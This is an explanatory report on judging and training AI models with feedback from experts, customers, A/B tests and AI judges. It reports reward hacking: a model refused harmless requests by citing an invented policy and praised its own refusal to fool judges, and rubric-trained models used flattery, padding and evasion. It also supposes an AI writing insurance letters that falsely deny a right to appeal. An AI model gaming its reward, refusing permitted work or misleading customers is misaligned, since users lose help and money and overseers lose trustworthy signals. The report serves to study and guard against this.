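2. The researchers trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce these scores. Non-reasoning judges learned to output only a score. Reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning too, then practised with reinforcement learning.
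3. Three small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, trained on about 117,000 other requests. The method was GRPO, which Shopify also used, and the reward was one judge's score.
4. At intervals, the training judge and the gold standard both scored the models' answers to new requests.

Most models trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually got the maximum score of 9 from that judge, while their gold-standard scores rose at first and then collapsed. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse either, at any of the four strengths tried.

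When the model was trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, its gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. The table compares five of the judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, but it also penalizes large differences between scores more than small ones.

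| Judge | Agreement with gold standard | Gold-standard scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

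Agreement on ordinary answers didn't predict training results. Two judges scored about 86 on agreement but had opposite results in training. A company that chose its judge by agreement alone would have picked the one with the highest score, which failed.

### High scores for refusing

The researchers then read about 100 answers from the Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge. The model had stopped doing the tasks. It consistently refused harmless requests, such as one for an essay about good habits, by citing a policy it had invented, and then added what looked like an independent assessment approving the refusal.

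The gold standard's instructions already required very low scores for answers designed to manipulate it. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but the refusals still got high scores.

The models trained with reasoning judges were therefore better only according to the gold-standard judge's scores, which they had learned to exploit. One plausible explanation is that the small reasoning judges acquired the gold standard's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, so answers that got inflated scores from them also got inflated scores from the gold standard. The other judges would have had more weaknesses that the gold standard did not share, and exploiting those would not have raised its scores.

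The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which scores Arena-Hard by comparing each answer with a rival model's. On creative writing, the Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama model, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult technical requests, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. Among other tricks, it made up extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as part of the user's request.

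A high score from a second judge is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved. However, OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, and a judge from another developer might have given the answers lower scores. The two Qwen models trained the same way scored lower on Arena-Hard, and newer judges may be less vulnerable. Anyone who read a few of the answers would have seen the problem immediately.

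### How selection finds a judge's errors

Overoptimisation is training or selection that keeps raising a proxy's score after real quality has started to fall. It can happen even with a judge that is accurate on ordinary outputs, because training favours high-scoring outputs, including ones the judge overrates.

The same effect appears without training when a judge chooses the best of several drafts. Suppose the headphone shop's AI writes n replies to each customer, and the shop sends the one its judge scores highest. The replies' quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is the quality plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. This judge picks the better of two random replies 75% of the time.

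Now suppose that 1% of drafts falsely promise a refund. Their quality is −3, but the judge always ranks them first.

| Drafts per customer | Score of chosen reply, random errors only | Its quality, random errors only | Chance of a false promise | Average quality with false promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.58 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 15% | 0.62 |
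| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 63% | −1.25 |

With only random errors, half of the apparent gain is not real, but more drafts still help. The false promises eventually reverse the gain, because a mistake that is rare in one draft is likely to appear at least once in 100 drafts. The shop could easily miss this when it tests the judge, since a reference set of 100 random replies would contain only about one false promise.

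### What researchers have measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurement. Liu and colleagues borrowed their design, in which a large reward model plays the part of people and smaller ones learn from its choices. For the best of n outputs, they found that the real gain follows this formula:

gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

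The distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far selection has moved from ordinary outputs. The constant α sets the initial benefit, and β sets how quickly the judge's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after testing up to 1,000 outputs per request, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

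Reward models with more parameters or more training data gave better results, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The KL penalty had the same effect on real quality as stopping the training earlier.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for DPO and related methods. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can start to fall before the first pass through the training data is complete.

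Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, from 6.9 to 13.8, so the gain rises by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model. It also implies that the KL divergence a company allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

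The proof assumes the company chooses which pairs to label without knowing anything about their quality. A company can try to do better by labelling the outputs that training has produced.

### Fresh labels and extra judges

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this approach over four rounds. In each round, the current model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 requests, and a large reward model chose the winners in place of people. The researchers then trained a new reward model, followed by a new language model.

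Heavy training made quality collapse after one round but not after four, although some overoptimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. The best results came from keeping the labels from every round and restarting the language model from its original version each time. Models that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover. The experiment used very small models and simulated labels, but the method is affordable. If a comparison takes a minute, one employee at the headphone shop could label 1,000 in about two working days.

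Using several judges has weaker support. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed combining reward models so that an output has to satisfy more than one. But Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from all rounds was hardly better than using only the latest one, although combining them worked better with larger models.

A second judge may be more useful as a check on training than as part of it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. One warning sign is a rise in the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, this kind of check would have exposed the non-reasoning judges but missed the fake refusals.

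### Rubrics as rewards

Many developers now write a separate rubric for each request and use the judge's total score as the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on medical and scientific questions. They used either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, and checked the results with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

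The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met. With the weak judge on medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three checking models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges typically made the same mistakes, giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely mentioned the right topic.

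A better judge therefore helps, but it can't make up for an incomplete rubric. When the three checking models compared answers using the rubric, they chose the answer from the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical questions, but without the rubric they chose the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered accuracy by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

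About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. As on HealthBench, a thorough answer can therefore score well even if some of it is wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing the weights would fix this. The checking models may also have their own biases.

Other studies have found similar problems. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the common results of training on rubrics. It mentions two partial remedies, updating the rubrics during training and adding negative criteria. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model trained on a score for surface features wrote longer answers with more citations and jargon, but stopped committing to a conclusion. The reward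 did not penalise avoiding the question, so evasion was the best strategy. If the shop's rubric gives points for an apology, the policy and a link, it also needs to penalise replies that never say whether the customer can have a refund.

### Yes/no principles from people's comments

Reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback (*RLBFF*; Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extracts criteria from feedback that people have already written about AI answers, instead of using a rubric written in advance. If a reviewer writes that some code works but lacks comments, the method records "yes" for correctness and "no" for including comments.

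The researchers, at NVIDIA, started with 40,821 pairs of answers, each with up to three reviews per answer. A language model extracted about 1.2 million judgments from the reviews on whether an answer met a principle, quoting the words that supported each judgment. The researchers removed judgments with no convincing quotation and those where the answer only partly met the principle. They then kept a principle only if all the reviewers of an answer had raised something similar, which left about 100,000 judgments. The majority of three volunteers agreed with the extracted judgment in 88.9% of the 126 examples checked.

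A reward model trained on these judgments can score an answer on any principle the user names. It chose the right answer 81.4% of the time on JudgeBench, a difficult test of judges. Wang and colleagues argue that naming the principle reduces reward hacking, because the model being trained can't earn points for unrelated features such as length. That seems reasonable for a single principle, but a set of principles can be as incomplete as a rubric. They also trained a language model that matched o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on three benchmarks. These results don't show that the method resists reward hacking, because AI judges score all three benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues' model later fooled one of them, Arena-Hard.

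The headphone shop could apply the same method to its supervisors' notes on replies. Requiring several reviewers to agree removes eccentric opinions, but it would also remove comments about faults that only one supervisor noticed, so somebody should read the rare comments before discarding them.

### Stopping before quality falls

Early stopping limits how long a model can learn to exploit the judge's errors, without changing the judge. The training judge's scores can't show when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, they peaked at or near the end of every run. With the weak judge, the medical model's results on HealthBench peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain.

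They also found a signal that doesn't require a second judge. It compares how likely the model is to write the same answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria, and when it stops shrinking, useful learning has probably ended. In every run, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the checking models' scores. But it measures what the model has learned from the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

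The safest measure is human judgment that training never uses. Meta did this on a small scale for AdLlama, when people compared some of its ad texts. Every few hundred training steps, the shop could have staff compare the current and original models' replies to 100 requests, without knowing which model wrote which. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so this would catch a collapse in quality but not a slow decline. If the shop also uses these comparisons to pick the best of ten versions, the winner's score may be partly luck, so the shop should confirm the result on new requests.

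This has less direct evidence behind it than the automated checks do, because most studies use a strong model in place of people. But a strong model can miss faults that a person notices immediately, as happened with the fake refusals. People can miss faults too, as they did with ChatGPT's flattering update, so the graders also need to check facts and policy.

### Judging stories

Reasoning doesn't always make a judge better at predicting what people like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and counts the one with more upvotes as better. The winner also had to be posted later, so that it couldn't have won just by having more time to collect votes. The researchers balanced the pairs by length too, because the longer story originally won 65% of the time.

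The researchers trained reward models on 43,827 pairs and tested them on 2,480 newer ones. The best trained models picked the winner 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers used explanations from GPT-4.1 to train judges to write out their reasoning first.

These results probably differ from Liu and colleagues' for two main reasons. First, their gold standard was a reasoning model, so its written reasoning was closely connected to the scores the small judges had to predict. Second, GPT-4.1's explanations aren't the reasons Reddit users voted as they did, and a reader may enjoy a joke without being able to explain why. Even in Liu and colleagues' experiment, reasoning judges that hadn't imitated the gold standard's reasoning failed in training.

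The studies also measured different things. Fein and colleagues measured accuracy on finished stories written by people. In the other experiment, the trained judges with and without reasoning performed similarly on fixed answers, and reasoning helped mainly when models were trained against the judges.

Reasoning can help a judge assess creative writing if the judge learns to use it well. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge, partly on LitBench, that first writes criteria for each request, such as atmosphere for a scary story. The judge scored 80.7% on LitBench. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a reward model that reasons before choosing scored 81.8% on pairs of English texts, about 30 points above the average for models that only output a score. That study compared different models, though, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

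A score of 78% on Reddit stories also doesn't guarantee that a judge can improve an AI's writing. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked people to choose between the stories their reward model ranked best and worst. People chose the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time. The AI stories may have been too similar for the ranking to matter much, and the paid raters may have had different tastes from Reddit users. On four of five other writing tests, which mostly use AI-written or edited text, the reward model scored between 47% and 54%, about the same as guessing.

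A company that wants to train on its readers' votes should therefore repeat this check on drafts from its own AI. If readers can barely tell the judge's top-ranked draft from its lowest-ranked one, training against that judge is unlikely to produce writing they prefer.

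## Choosing and combining the sources

None of the sources in these cases measures everything that makes an output good, so most companies will need more than one.

| Source | What it observes | Delay | Volume | Cost | Main bias | How a model can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Whether work meets a professional standard | Hours to weeks | Hundreds or thousands of verdicts | High; over an hour of an expert's time per GDPval comparison | Professional taste, perhaps including layout | Polish and thoroughness that hide errors |
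| Customer ratings | Whether the customer liked the reply | Seconds | Large only for popular services, since few people rate | Almost nothing | Unusual raters, who often rate before they know the result | Flattery, needless goodbyes |
| Customer behaviour | Whether people keep, change or ignore an output | Seconds to hours | Nearly every use | Low once the software records it | Habits, default settings, easy suggestions | Avoiding hard tasks, padding |
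| Outcome metrics | What happens afterwards, such as a click or a repeat call | Days to months | High for clicks, low for purchases | Low to record, but tests need many people | Other causes of the same event | Exaggeration, discouraging people from asking again |
| AI judges | Whether a text seems to meet written criteria | Seconds | Almost unlimited | Low per verdict, plus human labels to check them | Length, position, the judge's own model | Invented policies, text that only mentions the right topic |

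A second source is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Experts and AI judges both assess the text of a reply, not what customers do with it. Ratings and behaviour both come from customers, who often can't tell that a reply is false.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) shows how little a second opinion can add. Squoosh, a company that sells AI reviews of web pages, had an AI judge look at screenshots from 330 real A/B tests and predict which page had won. The judge's Cohen's kappa with the results was only 0.14, and on the tests with statistically significant results it was 0.11, which could be chance. Fifteen human experts agreed with one another fairly well (0.53), but they agreed with the results no more than expected by chance. They seem to have shared mistaken beliefs about what works. Plain accuracy would have hidden the problem, because the new page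 won about 76% of the tests. The result is more credible because it reflects badly on Squoosh's own product.

### In sequence

A company can use its sources in sequence, starting with the cheapest. An AI judge rejects weak candidates, people check the rest, and the company uses an A/B test to decide what to release.

Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends putting judges before A/B tests in this way. It uses a distinction from software engineering that *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (Schultzberg and Ottens, 2024) applies to recommendations. Verification checks that a change does what the team intended, and validation checks that it helps users. A judge can verify that a recommendation fits a listener's interests, but only an experiment shows whether people listen to it. Passing the judge is therefore necessary but not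 sufficient, as Kong and colleagues also say of Netflix's explanations.

Screening ideas with a judge before A/B testing mainly reduces wasted tests. About 12% of Spotify's A/B tests end with the company releasing an improvement. Suppose 12 of every 100 ideas would succeed, and a judge passes 80% of those and 40% of the others. About 45 ideas would reach the A/B test, and 21% of them would succeed. The company would run fewer than half as many tests but lose two or three good ideas.

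The judge can't replace the test, though. Spotify rolls back about 42% of its experiments, which it attributes to declines in other measures, such as crash rates or retention, that no earlier evaluation had caught. The figure, from Rydberg (2026), *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, also includes changes that only failed to improve their main metric, so the share that did harm may be lower. The post appears on the site of a testing product that Spotify sells.

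Like Shopify, Spotify recommends checking judges against the results of finished A/B tests. A handful of tests isn't enough, because a judge that guessed at random would pick the winner in at least four out of five tests about 19% of the time.

### How far a judge matched podcast listeners

Spotify has measured how well an AI judge predicts what individual listeners prefer. In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 47 people three podcast episodes recommended by each of two models, without saying which model was which. GPT-4.1 wrote a profile of each person from 90 days of listening, then used it to judge each episode and choose the better list.

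The judge matched 31 of the 47 listeners' choices, or 66%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A simple measure of text similarity matched 24. Listeners labelled eight comparisons a tie and the judge labelled only one, so the listener had no preference in at least seven of the judge's 16 mismatches. On single episodes, the judge had about a 64% chance of ranking one that suited the listener above one that didn't, compared with 50% for guessing. The abstract's phrase "high fidelity" overstates these results.

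But a judge that is often wrong about single items can still rank whole systems well. In *Do LLM-judges Align with Human Relevance in Cranfield-style Recommender Evaluation?* (Penha, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 predicted how interested 51 people would be in various films. Given one film that interested a person and one that didn't, it put them in the right order 56% of the time and the wrong order 18%, and tied them otherwise. When the researchers ranked recommendation systems by these predictions, about 93% of pairs of systems were in the same order as when ranked by the people's own labels. Those labels cost more than 10,000 Canadian dollars, and the researchers estimate that a judge would cost about a tenth of that.

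Random errors partly cancel out over many predictions, as with Meta's click data. A judge like Spotify's may therefore be good enough to choose which models to test, but not to label individual preference pairs for training.

### As weighted rewards

A company can also combine several scores into one reward by taking a weighted sum, as Meta did with scores for helpfulness, safety and heart reactions. AdLlama's reward is also a weighted sum, which subtracts penalties from a predicted click score.

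The weights can be misleading if some scores vary more than others. Suppose the headphone shop weights accuracy at 0.7 and warmth at 0.3. If its drafts typically differ by 0.1 points in accuracy and 1 point in warmth, these differences change the total by 0.07 and 0.30, so the model learns mainly to be warm. Dividing each score by its standard deviation fixes this. One standard deviation of extra warmth then makes up for losing 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 standard deviations of accuracy.

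Finding the right rate is difficult even for large companies. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, which rank posts by weighted sums of predicted clicks, comments and other actions. The participants had no agreed method for finding the weights that keep the most users. Testing weights would take many large, long experiments, and past data don't separate the effects of the posts from differences between the people who saw them.

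The shop can train several versions of the model, each weighting the qualities differently, and have staff and customers compare the replies. Weights work for qualities the shop is willing to trade off against each other, such as warmth and brevity, but not for accuracy, because warmth can't make up for falsely promising a refund.

### As limits

A limit is a standard that an output or a new version has to meet before any other score counts. Shopify applies limits during training through staged rewards. Spotify applies them in A/B tests through guardrails, metrics that must not get much worse.

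*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains that Spotify releases a change only if at least one success metric improves and every guardrail metric passes. For example, a team trying to increase music listening might use podcast listening as a guardrail, so that music listening doesn't grow by replacing podcasts. The researchers prefer this rule to a single weighted metric, which takes lengthy research to design and can leave staff unsure why it changed.

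A guardrail passes only if the test rules out a decline larger than a margin chosen beforehand. Suppose the margin is 1%. If podcast listening changes by −0.2%, give or take 0.5 points, the guardrail passes, because the worst plausible decline is 0.7%. If it changes by +0.1%, give or take 1.5 points, the guardrail fails, because a decline of 1.4% is still plausible.

Having several success metrics makes a false positive more likely. If a team tracks eight independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, a change with no effect has a 34% chance of appearing to improve at least one. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) recommends dividing the 5% by the number of success metrics. Guardrails don't count, because adding one can only make release harder. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, the threshold for each success metric is 2.5%, rather than the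 roughly 0.4% that results from dividing by all twelve.

Guardrails can also block good changes. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it will pass all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires a 98% chance on each guardrail, which takes about twice as many users. A small company should therefore pick two or three guardrails, covering the harms it is least willing to accept.

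### When an early result can stand in for a later one

An A/B test can still favour the wrong version if it ends too soon. Companies therefore look for surrogate outcomes, early measures that stand in for later ones.

The simplest surrogate is an early reading of the same measure. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of Netflix experiments to predict average results over 63 days. The early and late conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. Some of this agreement was to be expected, because most changes had no clear effect and the 63 days include the first 14.

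Launch decisions are a harder test of the early prediction. Of the versions Netflix would have launched based on it, 79% also had a clear benefit at 63 days. The prediction identified 65% of all versions with such a benefit, and it never favoured one that turned out to be clearly harmful. Netflix would need about 54% more tests to find the same number of improvements, but each would take less than a quarter of the time.

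A surrogate depends on two assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states formally:

- **Surrogacy:** the change affects the later outcome only through the early measure. Among users with the same early behaviour and background, knowing which version they received wouldn't help predict what they do later.
- **Comparability:** early and late results are related in the same way in the new experiment as in the older data.

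A Facebook experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe shows how a short-term metric can fail as a surrogate for a long-term outcome. Facebook removed some quality filters from the feeds of a random group of users, and the largest effects came from removing the filters against clickbait and pages built to show ads. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active. Presumably they had gradually lost interest in a worse feed, which the early activity didn't capture. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox.

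Reversals seem to be rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of 26 experts, including staff from 15 platforms, and most were not very worried about reversals. But the experts named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions, along with pricing and aggressive attempts to raise revenue in games. Preference data are meant to improve quality, so a company that trains on them has more reason than most to check for reversals.

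Optimising a surrogate can also break its link with the later outcome. One expert gave the example of a platform where people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the company starts sending a notification every seven days, more people will be active on day 7, but they may be no more likely to be active on day 60. Training a model on an early measure carries the same risk.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces long experiments, and that even a few are valuable. A smaller company can keep a random 5% of customers on the old version for six months and check whether the early winner is still ahead.

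### An insurer's letters

Suppose an insurer wants an AI to write letters explaining why it has declined a claim. A customer's ceiling has collapsed, and the policy covers burst pipes but not slow leaks. A good letter gives the true reason in plain words, cites the clause and explains how to appeal.

The insurer starts with a reference set of 300 letters. Three staff each label every letter as acceptable or not. At four minutes a letter, this takes 300 × 3 × 4 = 3,600 minutes, or 60 hours. If two people label every letter and the third reads only the 15% or so on which they disagree, the work takes 43 hours.

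Suppose 60 of the 300 letters are bad and the AI judge catches 48 of them. Its specificity is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 90%. Halving the interval's width would take 240 bad letters, which means spending 240 hours labelling 1,200 random letters. Oversampling bad letters takes less time. If half of the 300 are bad, the same 60 hours of labelling give an interval of about 74% to 86%.

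The insurer can look for bad letters among those about complicated policies or those that led to successful appeals. It shouldn't look among the letters that the judge rejected, because the judge would then seem to catch almost every bad letter. It also needs a random sample, since the selected letters may be unusually easy or hard to judge. It can then use the pass-rate correction to estimate how many ordinary letters are good.

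Next, the insurer chooses which outcomes to measure. Complaints are serious, but they are rare and slow to arrive. Repeat calls arrive within days, but staff have to record the reason for each one, because a call asking why the claim failed suggests an unclear letter, while a call asking how to appeal may mean that the customer understood it. Managers may be tempted to make reducing appeals the target, because appeals are easy to count and fewer of them would save money.

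Now suppose the AI learns to write a warm, confident letter saying that specialists have reviewed the claim and that the decision is final, when in fact the customer has the right to appeal. Of every 1,000 declined claims, the insurer should have paid 100. For simplicity, suppose those 100 customers would win an appeal and all others would lose.

| Per 1,000 declined claims | Accurate letter | Misleading letter |
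|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 150 | 60 |
| Successful appeals | 70 | 20 |
| Customers owed money who don't appeal | 30 | 80 |

Fifty more customers have lost money they were owed, yet the insurer's decisions seem to have improved, because appeals fall by 60% and the share that succeed falls from 47% to 33%. These customers believe the letter, so they have no reason to complain or call, and the harm won't show up in the number of complaints or calls either.

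The insurer can find it by having experienced staff review a random sample of 200 unappealed claims for each letter. They would expect to find about seven wrong decisions with the accurate letter and 17 with the misleading one.

A safer design starts with requirements that every letter must meet. Software checks the clause, the amount and the appeal deadline against the claim file, and the judge checks that the explanation matches the recorded reason. At 80% specificity, the judge will miss one bad letter in five, so staff read the letters before they go out. The insurer can then train for clarity and tone, using pairs of accurate letters in which staff and customers picked the better one. It can A/B test the best versions to see which leads to fewer calls asking for an explanation, with complaints and the review of unappealed claims as guardrails. A year later, it can check renewals to see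 whether fewer calls meant more satisfied customers.

### When the sources disagree

Sources often disagree because they measure different things. While developing a podcast model, Spotify's team found that one version scored higher on a measure based on past listening (0.512 to 0.295) and another scored higher with an AI judge (0.890 to 0.734). Twenty employees preferred the version the judge rated higher, by 52% to 29%, but with so few people this could easily be luck.

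Penha and colleagues suggest that the listening score was biased towards popular podcasts. Past listening includes only podcasts people came across, so a version gains little in score from recommending episodes of less familiar podcasts, even if people would have enjoyed them. The judge's score doesn't have this problem, but it can't show whether anyone will play an episode. The team used both scores and several rounds of human review to choose a version for an A/B test.

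How to settle a disagreement depends on what it is about. If customers and staff prefer different letters, the insurer, like the headphone shop, should follow its customers only when both letters are accurate. If the staff disagree about whether a letter must mention a weak ground for appeal, more labels won't help, because the insurer has to decide what it owes its customers.

When a main metric improves but a guardrail gets worse, Rydberg leaves the decision to human judgment. Rydberg also recommends defining guardrails before the test, since people who have seen the results can explain away any decline. The insurer should also name in advance who has the authority to decide. The head of claims or compliance could have a veto on questions of accuracy and customers' rights, while the manager responsible for the letters decides on tone. Nobody whose bonus depends on fewer appeals should have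 the final say. With GPT-4o, OpenAI let good test results outweigh testers' unease, which is a reason to let staff delay a release before they can prove that something is wrong.

Once the decision-maker settles a case, the insurer should add the letter and the reason for the decision to its reference set and revise the rubric if necessary. Otherwise the judge will repeat the disagreement.

### Customers' consent

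Customers may not realise how much of a conversation becomes training data. According to Han and colleagues, each example in Meta's heart-reaction dataset included up to ten turns of conversation, so a heart on one message could add much of the preceding conversation to the data. Hearts were also common in conversations where people treated the chatbot as a companion, and such conversations can be very personal. A heart can't serve as consent, because people who gave one were reacting to a message, and many people in the data never gave one. About 900,000 of the million examples had no heart.

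Getting consent is harder still for the insurer. Its letters and calls may mention illness, debt or a death in the family, and many countries' laws protect health information more strictly than other personal data. A customer waiting for a decision may also feel unable to refuse. The insurer should ask for consent after closing the claim, separately from its other terms, and make clear that refusing won't affect this claim or any later one. It should also tell customers whether outside annotators or an AI supplier will read the text, and whether it will be used for testing, training or both.

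Removing names helps, but a rare illness and a small town can still identify someone. A letter is also hard to withdraw, because deleting it from the dataset doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. The insurer should record which data went into each version of the model, so that it can leave the letter out when it next trains from the original model.

Customers who consent may also differ from those who don't. If customers with disputed claims refuse more often, the data will contain too few of the letters that matter most. If its data rules allow, the insurer can compare the two groups using simple counts, such as the type of claim and whether the customer appealed. Staff can then write fictional cases to fill the gaps.
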